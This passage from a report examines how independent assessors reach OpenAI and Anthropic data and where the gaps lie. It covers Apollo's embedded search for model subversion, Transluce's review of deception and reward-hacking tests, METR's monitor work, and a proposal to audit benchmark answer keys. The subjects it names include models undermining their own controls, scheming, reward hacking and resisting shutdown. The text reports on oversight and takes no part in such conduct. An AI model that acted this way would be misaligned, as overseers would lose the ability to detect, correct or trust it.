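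SecureBio also works on biological risks for the American government's centre and the European Commission. If it is wrong about which step in making a biological weapon amateurs usually fail at, the same mistake could appear in a lab's review, an American test and a European danger threshold. Their agreement would then look like strong evidence, even though all three relied on SecureBio.

### OpenAI's four assessors

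In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed to giving outside assessors employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November, but critics objected that the terms fell well short of that commitment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they may talk to. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, recalled asking colleagues why evaluators had to negotiate over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them employee-like access. thezvi quotes him in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and adds that none of the four organizations checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

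Transluce has the task closest to data verification. From early December it spends six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the trainers wanted). It can see some of the tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the model's unedited reasoning. It can also try some of its own tests.

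OpenAI decides which tests Transluce sees. If a company had 30 internal tests and showed an assessor ten, a clean result on those ten would be weak evidence about the other 20, because the company chose which ten to show. Transluce tries to limit this problem by publishing what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so outsiders have to rely on that committee to act on the unpublished parts.

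Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to look for subversion, meaning attempts by models to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They examine whether training encourages it, whether tests can bring it out, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

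For this work, the Apollo researchers get relevant training data and code, results from training runs with the rewards the model received, and intermediate versions of the model, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Training data can change what a test result means. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another nonprofit, gives the example of testing whether a model resists being switched off. He argues that only someone who has seen the training data and test logs can tell whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

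But OpenAI decides which data are relevant. It may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, though it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if it can confirm their statements independently or OpenAI formally attests to them. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) cites researchers who warned that these limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI on the same subject before, stress-testing OpenAI's anti-scheming training, so it is partly examining methods it already knows from the inside. This makes it better informed but perhaps less likely to question the approach.

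METR has a narrower job at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and error), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a further assessment of the monitors. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some. That looks more like consultancy than an audit. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, which raises doubts about Goodfire's independence.

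The Hugging Face investigation shows that outside researchers' conclusions can depend on how complete their records are. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, so if they had stopped after two days, they would have drawn conclusions from an incomplete record. They also had far more material than they could read and left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

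OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). This is sensible for a security hole that attackers could exploit. But when a test contains a wrong answer, developers and governments may keep relying on the score until somebody publishes the correction.

### Auditors by the end of the year

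Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, promising safety policies that include audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. The accord has no instructions for carrying out the reviews. It seems to have no legal force, and as of early October no government body had a role in enforcing it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

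Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed in December to each form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the companies will also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. They may therefore hire auditors before settling the standards the auditors are supposed to apply.

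If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. A voluntary agreement could still include the reforms tested there, though nothing published so far requires them. The six companies could pay into one fund and let somebody else assign the auditors, and each auditor could repeat part of another's work.

Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, under a law signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to do so. The annual requirement makes it harder for a company to stop inviting auditors after a bad report. Whether the audits cover test data will depend on what auditors treat as evidence. An auditor who only confirms that a company ran the tests it promised could approve a test in which a third of the official answers were wrong.

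### Who checks the data behind the tests?

The published terms show what each group can check. The table leaves out the auditors promised in the White House Accord because the companies haven't announced what those auditors will examine.

| Arrangement | Data it can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal records, roughly as Anthropic's risk teams see them | Customer data and model architecture |
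| SecureBio at Anthropic | Evidence for the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, as far as Anthropic shares it | Whatever Anthropic doesn't share |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment tests, with results and transcripts | That the selected tests are typical |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training data and records relevant to subversion | That OpenAI has shown everything relevant |
| METR at OpenAI | Records from one large training run | Other runs |
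| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Whether test questions and answers are right |

Most of this work concerns how a model behaves and whether the company would notice bad behavior. These are probably the most urgent questions after the incidents of 2026. But none of the published terms requires anyone to recheck a sample of the official answers in a lab's tests of medical, chemical or biological knowledge, or to find out whether the people who wrote those tests also made the training data.

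An auditor could do this without seeing the model's architecture, its training code or any customer data. Suppose a lab relies on a set of several thousand chemistry questions. The auditor draws 149 at random and pays chemists $150 an hour to check them at the lab's offices, so that the questions don't leak. If each question takes an hour, the check costs about $22,000. If the chemists are careful and find no errors, the auditor can be 95 percent sure that fewer than 2 percent of the answers are wrong.

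The auditor would have to find these chemists somewhere other than the vendor that supplied the questions. It should also ask the vendor which of the chemists had worked on the lab's training data. A lab that wants the audit to succeed could include a clause in its next contract with the vendor that requires the vendor to answer the auditor.
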